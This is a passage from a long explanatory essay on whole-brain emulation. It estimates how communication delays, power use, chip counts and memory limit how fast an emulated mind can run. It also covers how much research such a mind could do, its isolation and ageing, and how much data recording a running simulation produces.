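With a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, processors at S = 1,000 have 100 nanoseconds for each exchange, enough time for light to travel 20 metres. At S = 1,000,000 they have 0.1 nanoseconds, enough for light to travel 2 centimetres. To run at that speed, the four chips that held the square millimetre of cortex in the 2026 speed record would all have to fit within those 2 centimetres.

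These limits are for a bare cable. Real networks also have switches and interface circuits, and Feng and colleagues report 1.07 microseconds for one hop between computers on LineShine. If every step had to wait for one hop, the simulation could run at no more than about 93 times real time, even if the computation itself took no time. Wider links would not help much, because *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) found that the time to send a message typically matters more than the amount of data.

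This limit is looser for distant parts of the brain, because signals take longer to travel between them. *Accurate and efficient Simulation of very high-dimensional Neural Mass Models* (2020) uses a range of signal speeds between areas of the cortex that peaks at 6 to 9 metres per second. At 9 metres per second, a spike takes about 11 milliseconds, or 110 time steps, to travel 10 centimetres. Computers that model two areas that far apart can therefore be much further from each other than computers that model neighbouring neurons.

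| Speed factor | Time for a 0.1 ms delay | Longest cable | Time for an 11 ms delay | Longest cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 microseconds | 1 km | 550 microseconds | 110 km |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 20 m | 11 microseconds | 2.2 km |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 2 cm | 11 nanoseconds | 2.2 m |

A fast machine should be laid out like a brain, with neighbouring neurons on the same chip and long cables only where the brain has long axons. Light in fibre travels about 27 million times faster than a spike moving at 7.5 metres per second. If the layout matched perfectly, a machine 27 times as wide as a brain, or about 4 metres across, could run a million times faster than real time before delays in the long cables limited it. At a thousand times real time, it could be 4 kilometres across. The fastest axons carry spikes at up to 75 metres per second, and to match those connections at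 the same speed, the machine would have to be ten times smaller.

CerebroSim already partly uses this by sending long-delay spikes early. The delays in its human-scale model average 75.7 steps and range from 1 to 354. At S = 1,000, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, an average spike would have about 7.6 microseconds to arrive, enough for seven hops on LineShine. Spikes with one-step delays would still be late unless they stayed within one computer. Some of those very short delays are artifacts of the modelling, because the standard cortical network draws its delays from a bell curve cut off at one step. If no real delay between chips were shorter than 0.5 milliseconds, all the limits for neighbouring neurons would be five times looser.

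### Power

Schöfmann and colleagues measured the energy that their four chips used while simulating 15 minutes of activity. It came to 11,362 joules, or 13.16 nanojoules for each synaptic event. A human brain with 10^14 synaptic events per second would, at the same rate, use

13.16 × 10^-9 joules × 10^14 per second ≈ 1.3 megawatts

at real time. The power rises in proportion to speed, to 26 megawatts at S = 20 and 1.3 gigawatts at S = 1,000, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At S = 1,000,000 it would be 1.3 terawatts, more than a third of the world's average electricity generation. The energy per subjective day stays the same, at about 32 megawatt-hours. Speed doesn't make a thought cost more energy on these chips, but the mind has to pay for all its thoughts sooner.

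The real figure would probably be higher, because the measurement covers only the chips, not cooling or the control computers, and the test network's synapses didn't learn. The assumption of one spike per neuron per second is also low, since neurons in the test network fire about three times as often.

More detailed neuron models would need more computation and power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond for a point neuron, and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which models the ion channels that produce each spike. Dividing each neuron into pieces multiplies the count further, though they report that two to five pieces may be enough in many situations. With five pieces per neuron, a human brain needs roughly 3 × 10^17 operations per second just to update its neurons. An H100 does about 67 trillion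 such operations per second on 700 watts, so the updates would add at least 3 megawatts at real time and 3 gigawatts at S = 1,000. Simulating individual molecules would take so much more computation that Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic even for one neuron over a useful stretch of time.

Better hardware has been quickly reducing the energy that emulation needs. In 2018 the cortical test network used 9.94 microjoules per synaptic event on ordinary processors, about 750 times as much as in 2026. At the 2018 rate, a whole brain would have needed about a gigawatt to run in real time. The published measurements don't all include the same equipment, but that can't explain most of a difference this large.

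Physics would allow much more efficient chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If all of that power went to synaptic events, each would use about 0.2 picojoules, roughly 66,000 times less than on the record chips. Brains are probably not close to the limit either. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* discusses an estimate that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. If so, a whole emulation at S = 1,000,000 would need at least about 40 watts.

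No one knows how to build anything near that limit, and it doesn't include the energy needed to move data. By one estimate, an ordinary wire loses at least 0.1 electronvolts per bit for every nanometre. Sending one bit one centimetre would then take 0.16 picojoules, nearly as much energy as the brain uses per synaptic event. If each event required sending one bit that far, the wires alone would need 16 megawatts at S = 1,000,000. Optical links could avoid some of this loss over longer distances, but the chips would still need many short wires.

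The power and distance limits also make each other worse. A machine running at S = 1,000,000 can be at most about 4 metres across, and at today's efficiency it would have to shed 1.3 terawatts of heat from that space. Even if engineers could remove 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre uses, each synaptic event could use only 1 picojoule, about 13,000 times less than today's record. At S = 1,000 the machine can spread over kilometres, so the main problem is the cost of electricity.

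### How many chips one mind needs

A brain's power consumption can be calculated from its synaptic events, but the number of chips needed to emulate it depends on other things too. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a central estimate of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second to match the brain's abilities, which one or two dozen H100 chips could supply. The report notes that memory and memory bandwidth matter as well. Its estimate is for matching the brain's abilities by any method, but an emulation has to reproduce the brain's parts.

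A 2026 estimate is that each emulated mind would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent. It uses the detailed neuron model from Zanichelli and colleagues' report, with five pieces per neuron and 170 trillion synapses, rather than the round 10^14, whose strength changes briefly after each spike. A program that updated every synapse in every step would need 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. Reading all the synapses 10,000 times a second would take the full memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s, or perhaps a million with a good memory layout.

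Most of that work is unnecessary, because almost nothing happens at a typical synapse in a typical step. The author therefore assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a single calculation to find how far its state has decayed since the previous spike. This reduces the arithmetic to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, and memory becomes the bottleneck, because every synapse needs storage whether or not it is active. The author allows up to 32 bytes per synapse, including room for learning, or about 5 petabytes in all. Lower-precision numbers reduce this to about 3.5 petabytes. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation needs about 40,000 of them.

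The lower figures of 10,000 and 20,000 chips depend on discarding the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested that on a realistic brain model, and weak synapses may hold part of what makes someone a particular person, so the high end of the range seems more suitable for an emulated mind. Simpler synapses might fit on a smaller machine. Schöfmann and colleagues used only 7 bytes per synapse, which would mean 0.7 petabytes and about 9,000 H100s for 10^14 synapses, but their synapses cannot learn.

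The estimated top speed is about five times real time. With 20,000 chips, each has about 4.3 million neurons to update, which takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for delivering and exchanging spikes. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. This estimate is for a machine with just enough chips to hold the mind, so more chips or simpler neurons would allow a higher speed. It is also based on every chip synchronising after every step, without using the longer delays between distant regions to synchronise less often.

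Five times real time may be too optimistic for hardware that exists now. The biggest unknown in the estimate is the cost of sending spikes between chips, since most published tests of this method used a single chip. Fudan University's human-scale simulation used 14,012 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, with neurons firing at average rates of 7 to 30 times a second. Its chips were older, with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and its neurons were much busier than the estimate assumes, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, when the estimate appeared, this was the closest anyone had come to the estimated speed at that scale, and it was hundreds of times slower.

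At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per subjective hour if the mind runs at S = 5. An older estimate, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of network links a computer can follow each second. It puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, a range that includes the round figure of 10^14 synaptic events, and the cost at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The estimates agree partly by luck, since hardware prices have changed and the two calculations price different things. Still, both suggest that the first emulated minds would be much more expensive than human researchers.

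In 1994 Hanson imagined an upload living in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain that fits inside its head, runs about 260 times faster than real time and uses about 16 watts. He based the factor of 260 on the body's size, not on any computing limit. A body 260 times shorter than a person's can move its limbs about 260 times faster, so its owner would want a brain that is faster by the same factor. A larger or simulated body would call for a different speed.

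Hanson assumed that running a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of memory. The 2026 estimate is hundreds of times higher for arithmetic and almost 30 times higher for memory. He also assumed nanomechanical computers, which would calculate with moving parts built from individual atoms. At 16 watts, each instruction would use about 6 × 10^-17 joules, roughly 1/170,000 of the energy an H100 uses per operation. This is still about 20,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, so it breaks no physical law, but nobody has built such a computer.

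### One fast mind or several slower ones

The owner of a large computer could use it to run one mind quickly or several minds more slowly. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated minds, Hanson needed to know how slow the slowest would be. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the reasoning. A mind that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice as much processing but about the same amount of memory. If M is the cost of its memory per hour and P the cost of the processing it needs at real time, then

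cost per hour = M + P × S

cost per subjective hour = M ÷ S + P

At high speeds memory adds little to the cost of running a mind, so two minds at S = 10 cost little more than one at S = 20. A slower mind needs its memory for longer to do the same amount of thinking, which raises the memory cost. Once memory is the larger part of the cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson therefore expected the slowest minds to run at the speed where memory and processing cost about the same. Using numbers that Grace's group collected, he put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

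The 2026 estimate implies a much higher speed. The 20,000 chips in that estimate are needed mainly to store the synapses, but they also have enough processing power to run the mind at about S = 5. Running it in real time on the same chips would save only some electricity. Most of the gap between the estimates probably comes from the kind of memory. Hanson used ordinary storage prices, including those of hard disks, which are fast enough for a mind running ten billion times slower than a person. A mind that thinks at human speed or faster needs its synapses in fast memory, which on an H100 comes attached to an expensive processor.

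The effect of adding chips depends on how long each step spends on communication. Suppose the 11 microseconds of neuron updates can be divided evenly among any number of chips, but the 9 microseconds for spikes stays the same. The table compares using all the chips to run one mind with using each group of 20,000 to run a separate mind.

| Chips | Speed of one mind on all of them | Number of separate minds at S = 5 | Subjective hours per hour, all minds together |
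|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 6.9 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 5 | 25 |
| 400,000 | 10.5 | 20 | 100 |

Using twenty times as many chips would make one mind run only about twice as fast, and most of their memory would be empty because a faster mind needs no more memory. Shortening the exchange to 1 microsecond would raise the maximum speed from 11 to 100 times real time, but running separate minds on the chips would still produce more thinking in total.

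Adding hardware speeds up a simulation much more efficiently when it is far from this ceiling. CerebroSim's human-scale network needed at least 4,608 computers to fit in memory, and on four times as many it ran about 3.8 times faster. So extra hardware could speed up one slow emulated mind almost as efficiently as it could run more minds. Speeding up one mind would become inefficient only as communication began to take up most of each step.

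Slower minds might also save energy. Hanson noted that larger, slower bodies could run much cooler with reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and waste less energy the more slowly they work. On such machines a subjective hour would take more energy at high speed, unlike on today's chips. The engineer who proposed a multiplier for every connection expected nobody to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware get more economic value out of the same silicon and power. An owner who wanted as many hours of thinking as possible would therefore run more minds at lower speed, and would pay extra for speed only if some of the work had to be done in sequence (see *How much research a faster mind can do*).

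## How much research a faster mind can do

At S = 20, a subjective year takes a little over 18 calendar days. At S = 1,000 it takes just under nine hours, and at S = 1,000,000 about 32 seconds. At these speeds, a forty-year career would take two years, two weeks and 21 minutes respectively.

Speeding up a researcher's mind would probably not increase their output by the same factor. Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage from the book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, assumes that it would. Bostrom's emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times human speed, and does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. A five-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed does contain 5.7 subjective years, but few PhD students would finish in that time if every experiment, program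 and reply from a supervisor took 10,000 times as long as usual.

### A fast mind's slow computer

In 2011 Jacob Cannell, a video game programmer, described what life might be like for a mind at S = 1,000,000. Everything that had not sped up, including computers, would seem a million times slower. A processor that ticks a billion times a second would tick a thousand times per subjective second. Compiling even a simple program, which takes perhaps half a minute, would take a subjective year.

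Such a mind could not have a realistic simulated room, either. Smooth graphics need about 60 images per subjective second, which leaves a billion-tick processor about 17 ticks for each image. Cannell thought existing graphics chips needed around a million. Adding chips stops helping once every pixel has its own arithmetic unit, so Cannell imagined the mind in a dark room with a slow text terminal. There it could sensibly do work that needs little computing, such as mastering philosophy or mathematics from books, or writing books of its own, which at one per subjective year would come out every 30 seconds of real time.

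A scientific programmer objected that computers had been far slower fifty years earlier, and that this had not made writing a better career than programming. The comparison is fairer at lower speeds. At S = 20, a modern 3-gigahertz processor would feel like a 150-megahertz one, about what a desktop computer had in the mid-1990s. At S = 5, the top speed in the 2026 hardware estimate, slow computers would be only a nuisance. The fast mind would also have far more processors than anyone had in the past. Even at S = 1,000,000, an H100 would do 67 million operations per subjective second, though only on jobs that can be split into many pieces.

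### When part of the work has to wait

A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. Suppose that a project takes one year at normal speed, and that the researcher spends a share w of the year waiting for things that won't speed up, such as a chemical reaction or somebody's reply. For a mind with speed factor S, the thinking shrinks to (1 − w)/S years, but the waiting still takes w years. So

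gain = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/S)

| Share of the work that waits | Gain at S = 20 | Gain at S = 1,000 | Gain at S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 19.6 | 500 | 999 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If waiting makes up 1 per cent of a project, the gain can never exceed 100, and if it makes up 10 per cent, the gain can never exceed 10. Raising S from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes a thousand times as much power on today's chips, but barely increases the gain for a project with 10 per cent waiting.

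The waiting would also be unpleasant. If 1 per cent of the year-long project is waiting, the project takes four days at S = 1,000. The mind thinks for about nine hours of those four days, which it experiences as a year, and waits for the rest, which it experiences as ten years.

The scientific programmer first put w at 1 per cent, even for simulations that run for days or weeks. Cannell replied that a single week-long simulation takes 1 per cent of two years, and that waiting for computers could take 10 to 30 per cent of a day in game development. The programmer then settled on about 10 per cent. These are two people's impressions of their own jobs, and a biologist who has to wait for cells to grow would presumably give a higher figure.

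### Ways round the waiting

People organise work to suit normal thinking speed, and a faster mind could organise it differently. The programmer proposed splitting a game into a hundred pieces, writing the code for all of them, and compiling them in one batch. A hundred jobs then share each wait, which cuts w from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent and raises the maximum gain from 10 to 1,000. Cannell objected that at S = 1,000,000 a subjective year would pass before the first error message, and the mind would have forgotten what it had written. The programmer answered that it would have time to write careful notes and relearn its own code. Both thought the mind should build better parallel software early, and the programmer was willing to spend 100,000 subjective years on it, or about a month of outside time.

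Another participant suggested that the mind do for itself whatever work it was waiting for. Someone who improves shared software normally sends the change to its maintainers and waits for their answer. A fast mind could make its own copy, rewrite and test it over a few subjective months, and send the maintainers the finished version. None of these tricks helps if each job depends on the result of the one before, because the mind then has to wait for the jobs one at a time.

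Slowing down makes waiting easier to bear but doesn't shorten it in real time. A mind that dropped to S = 1 for an hour-long wait would experience an hour, and one that its operators paused and restarted from a snapshot would experience nothing. The ten subjective years of waiting in the example would disappear, but the project would still take four days.

The remaining option is to choose problems that need only thought. Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* tests this idea with a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes for every day outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. The occupants can't order a missing part, email another scientist for unpublished figures, or hear from anyone outside that their approach is crazy, and they come out a year older. Mathematicians could work there, but mathematics is rarely urgent enough to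 make that worthwhile.

Gwern then argues that an emulated mind escapes most of these penalties. It can contact the outside world, switch tasks during a delay, slow itself to normal speed, and earn a dozen doctorates without aging. This answers the complaint about isolation well. Amdahl's law still limits the gain, though. To a mind running at 365 times normal speed, a web page that loads in a second would seem to take six minutes. Hanson, who imagined an economy of fast minds, also calls it a myth that their speed alone would much increase economic growth.

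### Experiments on a copy

An emulated mind that wants to study itself is better placed than most scientists because its subject is a program. It needs no laboratory animals or microscope. It can start a copy of itself from a snapshot, silence a group of simulated neurons, and test whether the copy still recognises a face. It can then run a second copy from the same snapshot with nothing silenced. Researchers who experiment on living brains can't compare two subjects that were identical until the experiment began.

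However, the copy needs time to run. If an experimenter runs a copy for 24 simulated hours to see how a night's sleep changes a new memory, the run takes about 86 seconds of outside time at S = 1,000. But an experimenter who is also running at S = 1,000 waits a full subjective day for the result, as a psychologist would with a human volunteer.

Running the copy faster than the experimenter would bring the result sooner, but it takes more hardware and eventually meets the limits on distance and communication (see *What limits the speed of an emulated human brain*). If the copy is already at top speed, the experimenter can slow down or pause instead. With every quantity on the right measured at normal speed, the whole project takes

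calendar time = thinking ÷ S of the experimenter + experiments ÷ S of the copy + outside waiting

The first two terms add up if the experimenter pauses during every run, but they overlap, and the project finishes sooner, if it thinks about something useful while the copies run.

Some experiments would be short, but there could be a huge number of them. Silencing each of the 86 billion neurons in turn, for one simulated second each, would take a single copy about 2,700 simulated years. At S = 1,000 that is 2.7 calendar years, and a thousand copies could finish in a day. Testing every pair of neurons would take more than 100 trillion simulated years, so the mind would have to choose which experiments to run. It could also test a small circuit without simulating the rest of the brain. Four chips have simulated a square millimetre of cortex this way at S = 22.7.

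Cannell's point about slow computers also applies when the mind analyses its results. An analysis that takes an hour of outside time would take 42 subjective days at S = 1,000. So w is smaller for self-study than for laboratory science, but it is not zero.

### Questions that need living tissue

Experiments on an emulated mind can reveal only the mechanisms its modellers included. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan to create emulated minds before 2040. The participants included Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the plan's author, who goes by davidad. Davidad argued that people react too quickly for thought to depend on chemicals spreading through brain tissue, so it must depend on electrical signals in cell membranes and chemical signals across synapses. But membranes contain many kinds of protein, probably including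 dozens that behave quite differently, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how many of each kind there are. Davidad gave a 70 per cent chance that these proteins would be an obstacle, and a 30 per cent chance that glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, would be one.

Someone has to measure both the size of synapses and their proteins in real tissue to find out whether one predicts the other. Running an emulation faster can't answer this, because the emulation already assumes an answer. It also doesn't speed up the tissue. A commenter noted that some worms store what they learn about temperature inside single neurons, through a process that needs new proteins and takes several hours. An observer running at S = 1,000 would experience a four-hour experiment as five and a half months.

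The participants proposed testing their methods on organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a dish. A team would record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan behaved the same way. Sandberg worried that if it didn't, the fault might lie in the simulator, the scan, the recording or some mechanism nobody had thought of, and researchers could go on adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data.

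A mind that only wants to understand itself can ignore many of these questions. If its makers left out glia, its memory works without glia, and copies of itself are the right thing to experiment on. But if the omission damaged it, the mind might need data from living tissue to find out what to put back.

Davidad expects that uploads made by any process known so far would be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter thought this would make them nearly useless, because people work things out over hours and weeks by permanently changing their synapses. The discussion's organiser suggested that a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, uploaded just before the exam, might still solve the problems. The commenter agreed that this was possible but said most of the work had happened in the months of practice. An emulated physicist who couldn't build on new ideas would not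 write groundbreaking papers. Notes would help somewhat, but at S = 1,000 such a mind would spend the 2.7 years it experiences each day rereading them.

### Isolation

Hanson expected in 1994 that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Experiments on people have covered only milder conditions. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* describes four volunteers who left a sealed habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026. Their messages took up to 22 minutes each way, so an answer could take 44 minutes. A mind running at S = 1,000 would experience the same wait for an answer that took about 2.6 seconds. At S = 1,000,000, it would experience the length of the whole mission in 33 seconds, and would wait almost two years for someone who took a minute to reply.

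The crew coped well. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports that one member received more than 4,000 emails and the crew went two weeks without outside contact. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, told NASA that on most days she did not feel isolated, because she had three teammates. An emulated mind could also have company if other minds ran at the same speed nearby. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) calculates that minds at S = 1,000 can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other.

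Having company can cause problems too. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (2026) followed an Antarctic team through a ten-month winter with wearable sensors and psychological questionnaires. Although the team members lived at close quarters, they split into subgroups and grew more suspicious of each other.

Isolation may also affect the brain itself. The review *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (2026) describes a crew whose dentate gyrus, a region involved in forming memories, had shrunk by about 7 per cent after 14 months at the Neumayer III station in Antarctica. The crew also did worse on tests of spatial processing and attention. Crew members at another station, Concordia, lost grey matter in several regions and had regained part of it five months after leaving. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* (2021) reports changes in the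 brain wiring of volunteers who spent 520 days in isolation for the MARS500 project.

Evidence on whether isolation impairs thinking is less consistent. *Social isolation during COVID‐19 lockdown impairs cognitive function* (2021) cites a review in which 63.6 per cent of Antarctic studies found some impairment, but also cites studies in which crews' performance held steady or improved. It notes that expeditions choose their members carefully and that a large polar crew may provide enough social contact. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings on the psychological effects of confinement on prisoners, who have not volunteered for it, as mixed.

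Not all of this would carry over to an emulated mind. Antarctic crews live with cold, darkness and poor sleep, and Concordia's air is thin, so isolation may not be the only cause of the changes. A simulated world could have sunshine and open country, at least at speeds where computers can still render it. Tissue would shrink in an emulation only if the modellers had included the processes responsible. But at S = 1,000, an emulation would live through the longest of these stays, 520 days, in 12.5 hours of real time, and nobody has tested what decades of such a life do to a person.

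### Growing old without an ageing body

In people, long experience comes with an ageing body, so it is hard to tell which makes learning harder in old age. An emulated mind would separate the two. Its makers could leave out the decay of cells and blood vessels, but it would still accumulate experiences in a fixed number of synapses unless someone gave it more. No one is known to have lived much past 120, so there is no direct evidence about what happens to a mind with more experience than that.

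Hanson's argument that emulated minds eventually fail considers only the effects of experience. He reasons that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. In *The Age of Em* he expects emulated minds to become unable to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries and have to retire. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he gives a useful career of perhaps one century. His 1994 guess was a few hundred or a few thousand years. None of these figures was measured, and the analogy with other complex systems does little to show whether the limit is 80 years or 800.

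A century-long career would take five years at S = 20, 37 days at S = 1,000 and 53 minutes at S = 1,000,000. The operators could then start again from a younger snapshot, a remedy Hanson suggested for workers who need long training. The younger copy would have to learn its predecessor's discoveries from notes. Research would pass from one generation to the next much as it does now, and each generation would need longer to catch up unless somebody simplified the earlier findings.

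### One fast researcher or many copies

The same chips produce more total thinking if they run many minds at moderate speed than if they run one very fast, but copies can replace speed only as far as the research can be divided among them. For example, a problem might need 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 divide into five-year projects and 100 form four 25-year pieces whose steps must be done in order. At normal speed, 180 copies could finish the five-year projects in five years and four more could finish the long pieces in 25, but adding more copies would not shorten the 25 years. At five times normal speed the whole programme would take five years, and at 1,000 times about nine days.

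In self-study, copies could divide up the tests that silence groups of neurons, but developing a new concept to explain the results might require one mind to think about them for years. A mind working alone would not have to brief colleagues. Hanson suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lives building a single software system.

Trammell (2026) examines the same problem for AI researchers in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if someone can give them different useful tasks and combine the results. Identical copies are easy to coordinate because they start out knowing the same things, but they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have moved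 faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. Shared biases would be a particular handicap in self-study, where every copy would begin with the same mistaken ideas about itself, so an emulated mind would benefit from having some colleagues who were copies of other people.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company that goes from 4,000 employees to 200,000, all as good as the best researchers today and each with 50 times as much time to work, while its computing power stays the same. Their best guess, from comparing imaginary companies, is that it would make progress about 20 times faster. If speed alone produced this gain, Amdahl's law would imply that about 3 per cent of the work was waiting. Since the extra staff and skill should help too, the share implied by their estimate must be larger.

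The proposal in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* was to run AI safety researchers faster instead of trying to make them more productive. One commenter thought that a community of such researchers could solve their problem if they had a hundred years. Another guessed that they would spend the century settling on a plausible but wrong answer. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as doubting that 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without first making people more intelligent. These doubts resemble Vinge's about the fast dog, but they are strongest for problems where researchers can't tell whether they have succeeded. A mind studying itself can at least test its theory by predicting what a copy will do and then running the copy.

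Some of those checks would depend more on speed than on the number of copies. To find out whether a change to memory causes trouble after 50 years, the mind would have to run an altered copy for 50 simulated years. Running a thousand more copies would not shorten this test, which would take ten years at S = 5 and 18 days at S = 1,000.

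## Recording a running simulation at each level of detail

An emulated mind that experiments on copies of itself will want to see what happens inside them. Neuroscientists see little of this in a living brain, because an electrode picks up only the cells near it. In a simulator, every quantity in the model is stored in the computer's memory, and a program can copy any of them. NEST, the simulator that Kurth and colleagues ran on ordinary processors, has recording devices for this. *Constructing Neuronal Network Models in Massively Parallel Environments* describes a NEST network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose links are synapses. A recording device is another node, which the researcher links to the neurons of interest. According to *NEST Desktop, an Educational Application for Neuroscience*, it returns each neuron's identity number with either its spike times or its voltage at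 regular intervals.

An emulated mind's state could be inspected, at least on digital hardware, but copying, moving and storing the numbers takes time. A record, like an experiment on a copy, can also reveal only what the modellers put into the simulation. In the standard cortical test network, for example, someone trying to explain why a neuron fired could trace part of its input to other neurons, but the rest comes from a random-number generator that stands in for the surrounding cortex.

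*PyGeNN* (Knight, Komissarov and Nowotny, 2021) describes a small network that learns with the help of dopamine, a neuromodulator. The model stores one number for the dopamine level around each excitatory neuron. An observer can read that number at any step, but the model has no dopamine molecules or receptors to record.

In the same model, the number in memory may be out of date. Each learning synapse has a "trace" of recent activity that fades with a time constant of one second. Like the emulation in the 2026 hardware estimate, the program calculates how far the trace has faded only when something next happens at that synapse. If the stored value is 1.0 and half a second has passed, the true value is about 0.61. An observer who reads the memory directly has to apply the same formula to get the current value.

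### How much data one second produces

Spikes take the least storage to record. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, and the time step within a second takes 14, so a spike fits in 8 bytes. At one spike per neuron, a simulated second takes 0.69 terabytes.

The voltages take far more space, because every neuron has one at every step. With 4 bytes per number, the total is

86 billion neurons × 10,000 steps × 4 bytes ≈ 3.4 petabytes

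NEST uses 8 bytes per number, which would double the storage needed. Recording the strengths of all 10^14 synapses in the same way would take 4 exabytes, or 4,000 petabytes.

Most of those 4 exabytes would be repeated values, because in many learning rules a synapse's strength changes only when one of its two neurons fires. On average, one spike crosses each synapse per simulated second. Recording the new strength only when a spike crosses takes 0.4 petabytes for each simulated second, and also recording it when the receiving neuron fires brings the total to about 0.8 petabytes.

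Finer models produce more data to record. If each neuron is divided into five pieces, and each piece is described by four numbers (its voltage and the three channel variables of the Hodgkin-Huxley model), recording one simulated second takes 69 petabytes. With 1,000 pieces per neuron and ten numbers per piece, it takes about 34 exabytes.

A simulation at the level of single molecules would have to track about 10^21 protein molecules, since a brain contains something like 100 grams of protein. Recording three coordinates for each of them every 0.1 milliseconds would take roughly 10^26 bytes per simulated second, thousands of times the capacity of all the digital storage in the world. The actual requirement would be higher, because molecules move a long way in 0.1 milliseconds and the simulation would need much shorter steps.

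A faster simulation produces the same data in less time. The table gives the volume of data per simulated second and the rate at which a computer would have to handle it.

| What the program records | Per simulated second | Per real second at S = 20 | At S = 1,000 | At S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 0.69 TB | 14 TB | 690 TB | 690 PB |
| Synaptic strengths, when a spike crosses | 0.4 PB | 8 PB | 400 PB | 400 EB |
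| Neuron voltages, every step | 3.4 PB | 69 PB | 3,400 PB | 3,400 EB |
| Five pieces per neuron, every step | 69 PB | 1,400 PB | 69 EB | 69,000 EB |
| Synaptic strengths, every step | 4 EB | 80 EB | 4,000 EB | 4 million EB |

An H100 chip can move about 3.35 terabytes a second in and out of its fast memory, so the 20,000 chips in the 2026 hardware estimate could together move 67 petabytes a second. Recording the voltages alone would use a quarter of that bandwidth at S = 5, the chips' estimated top speed. The voltages would fill the chips' 1.6 petabytes of memory in less than half a simulated second, even if the emulation needed none of it, so most of the data would have to go to external storage.

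Storage is much slower than memory. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, has one of the fastest storage systems, which can write about 31 terabytes a second and hold about 230 petabytes. This system could keep up with a whole brain's spikes until about S = 45, and would be full after four subjective days. Keeping up at S = 1,000 would take 22 such systems. If the simulation had to wait while Aurora stored every voltage, each simulated second would take almost two minutes, and the storage would be full after 67 simulated seconds. Storing every synaptic strength at every step would take a day and a half per simulated second.

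### What recording has cost in real simulators

Even recording spikes can slow a simulation down if the program handles them badly. Knight and colleagues work on GeNN, a simulator for graphics chips, and PyGeNN lets researchers control it from Python. They ran the cortical test network on four machines, from a 15-watt embedded board to a Titan RTX workstation card, and measured how much time each spent computing neurons and synapses and how much it spent on everything else.

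GeNN originally stopped after every step so that the main processor could copy the list of neurons that had just fired. The main processor therefore had to synchronise with the graphics chip 10,000 times per simulated second, copying about 25 neuron ID numbers each time. The delay was worst on a Windows computer, where the operating system queued each request to the graphics chip.

In the new version, the spikes stay on the graphics chip until the end of the run. This cut the overhead by up to a factor of ten, and the Windows computer ran the whole simulation about twice as fast. The Titan RTX ran it faster than real time, with a real-time factor of 0.7 in Senk and colleagues' review.

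The new version stores spikes as a grid of bits, one for each neuron at each step, with a 1 for a spike and a 0 for none. For 100,000 neurons and 10,000 steps, this takes about 120 megabytes. A list of the neurons that fired would be about a hundred times shorter at normal firing rates. But unlike the grid's size, the list's length isn't known in advance, so the program would have to keep checking whether it still had room, which would bring back the delays.

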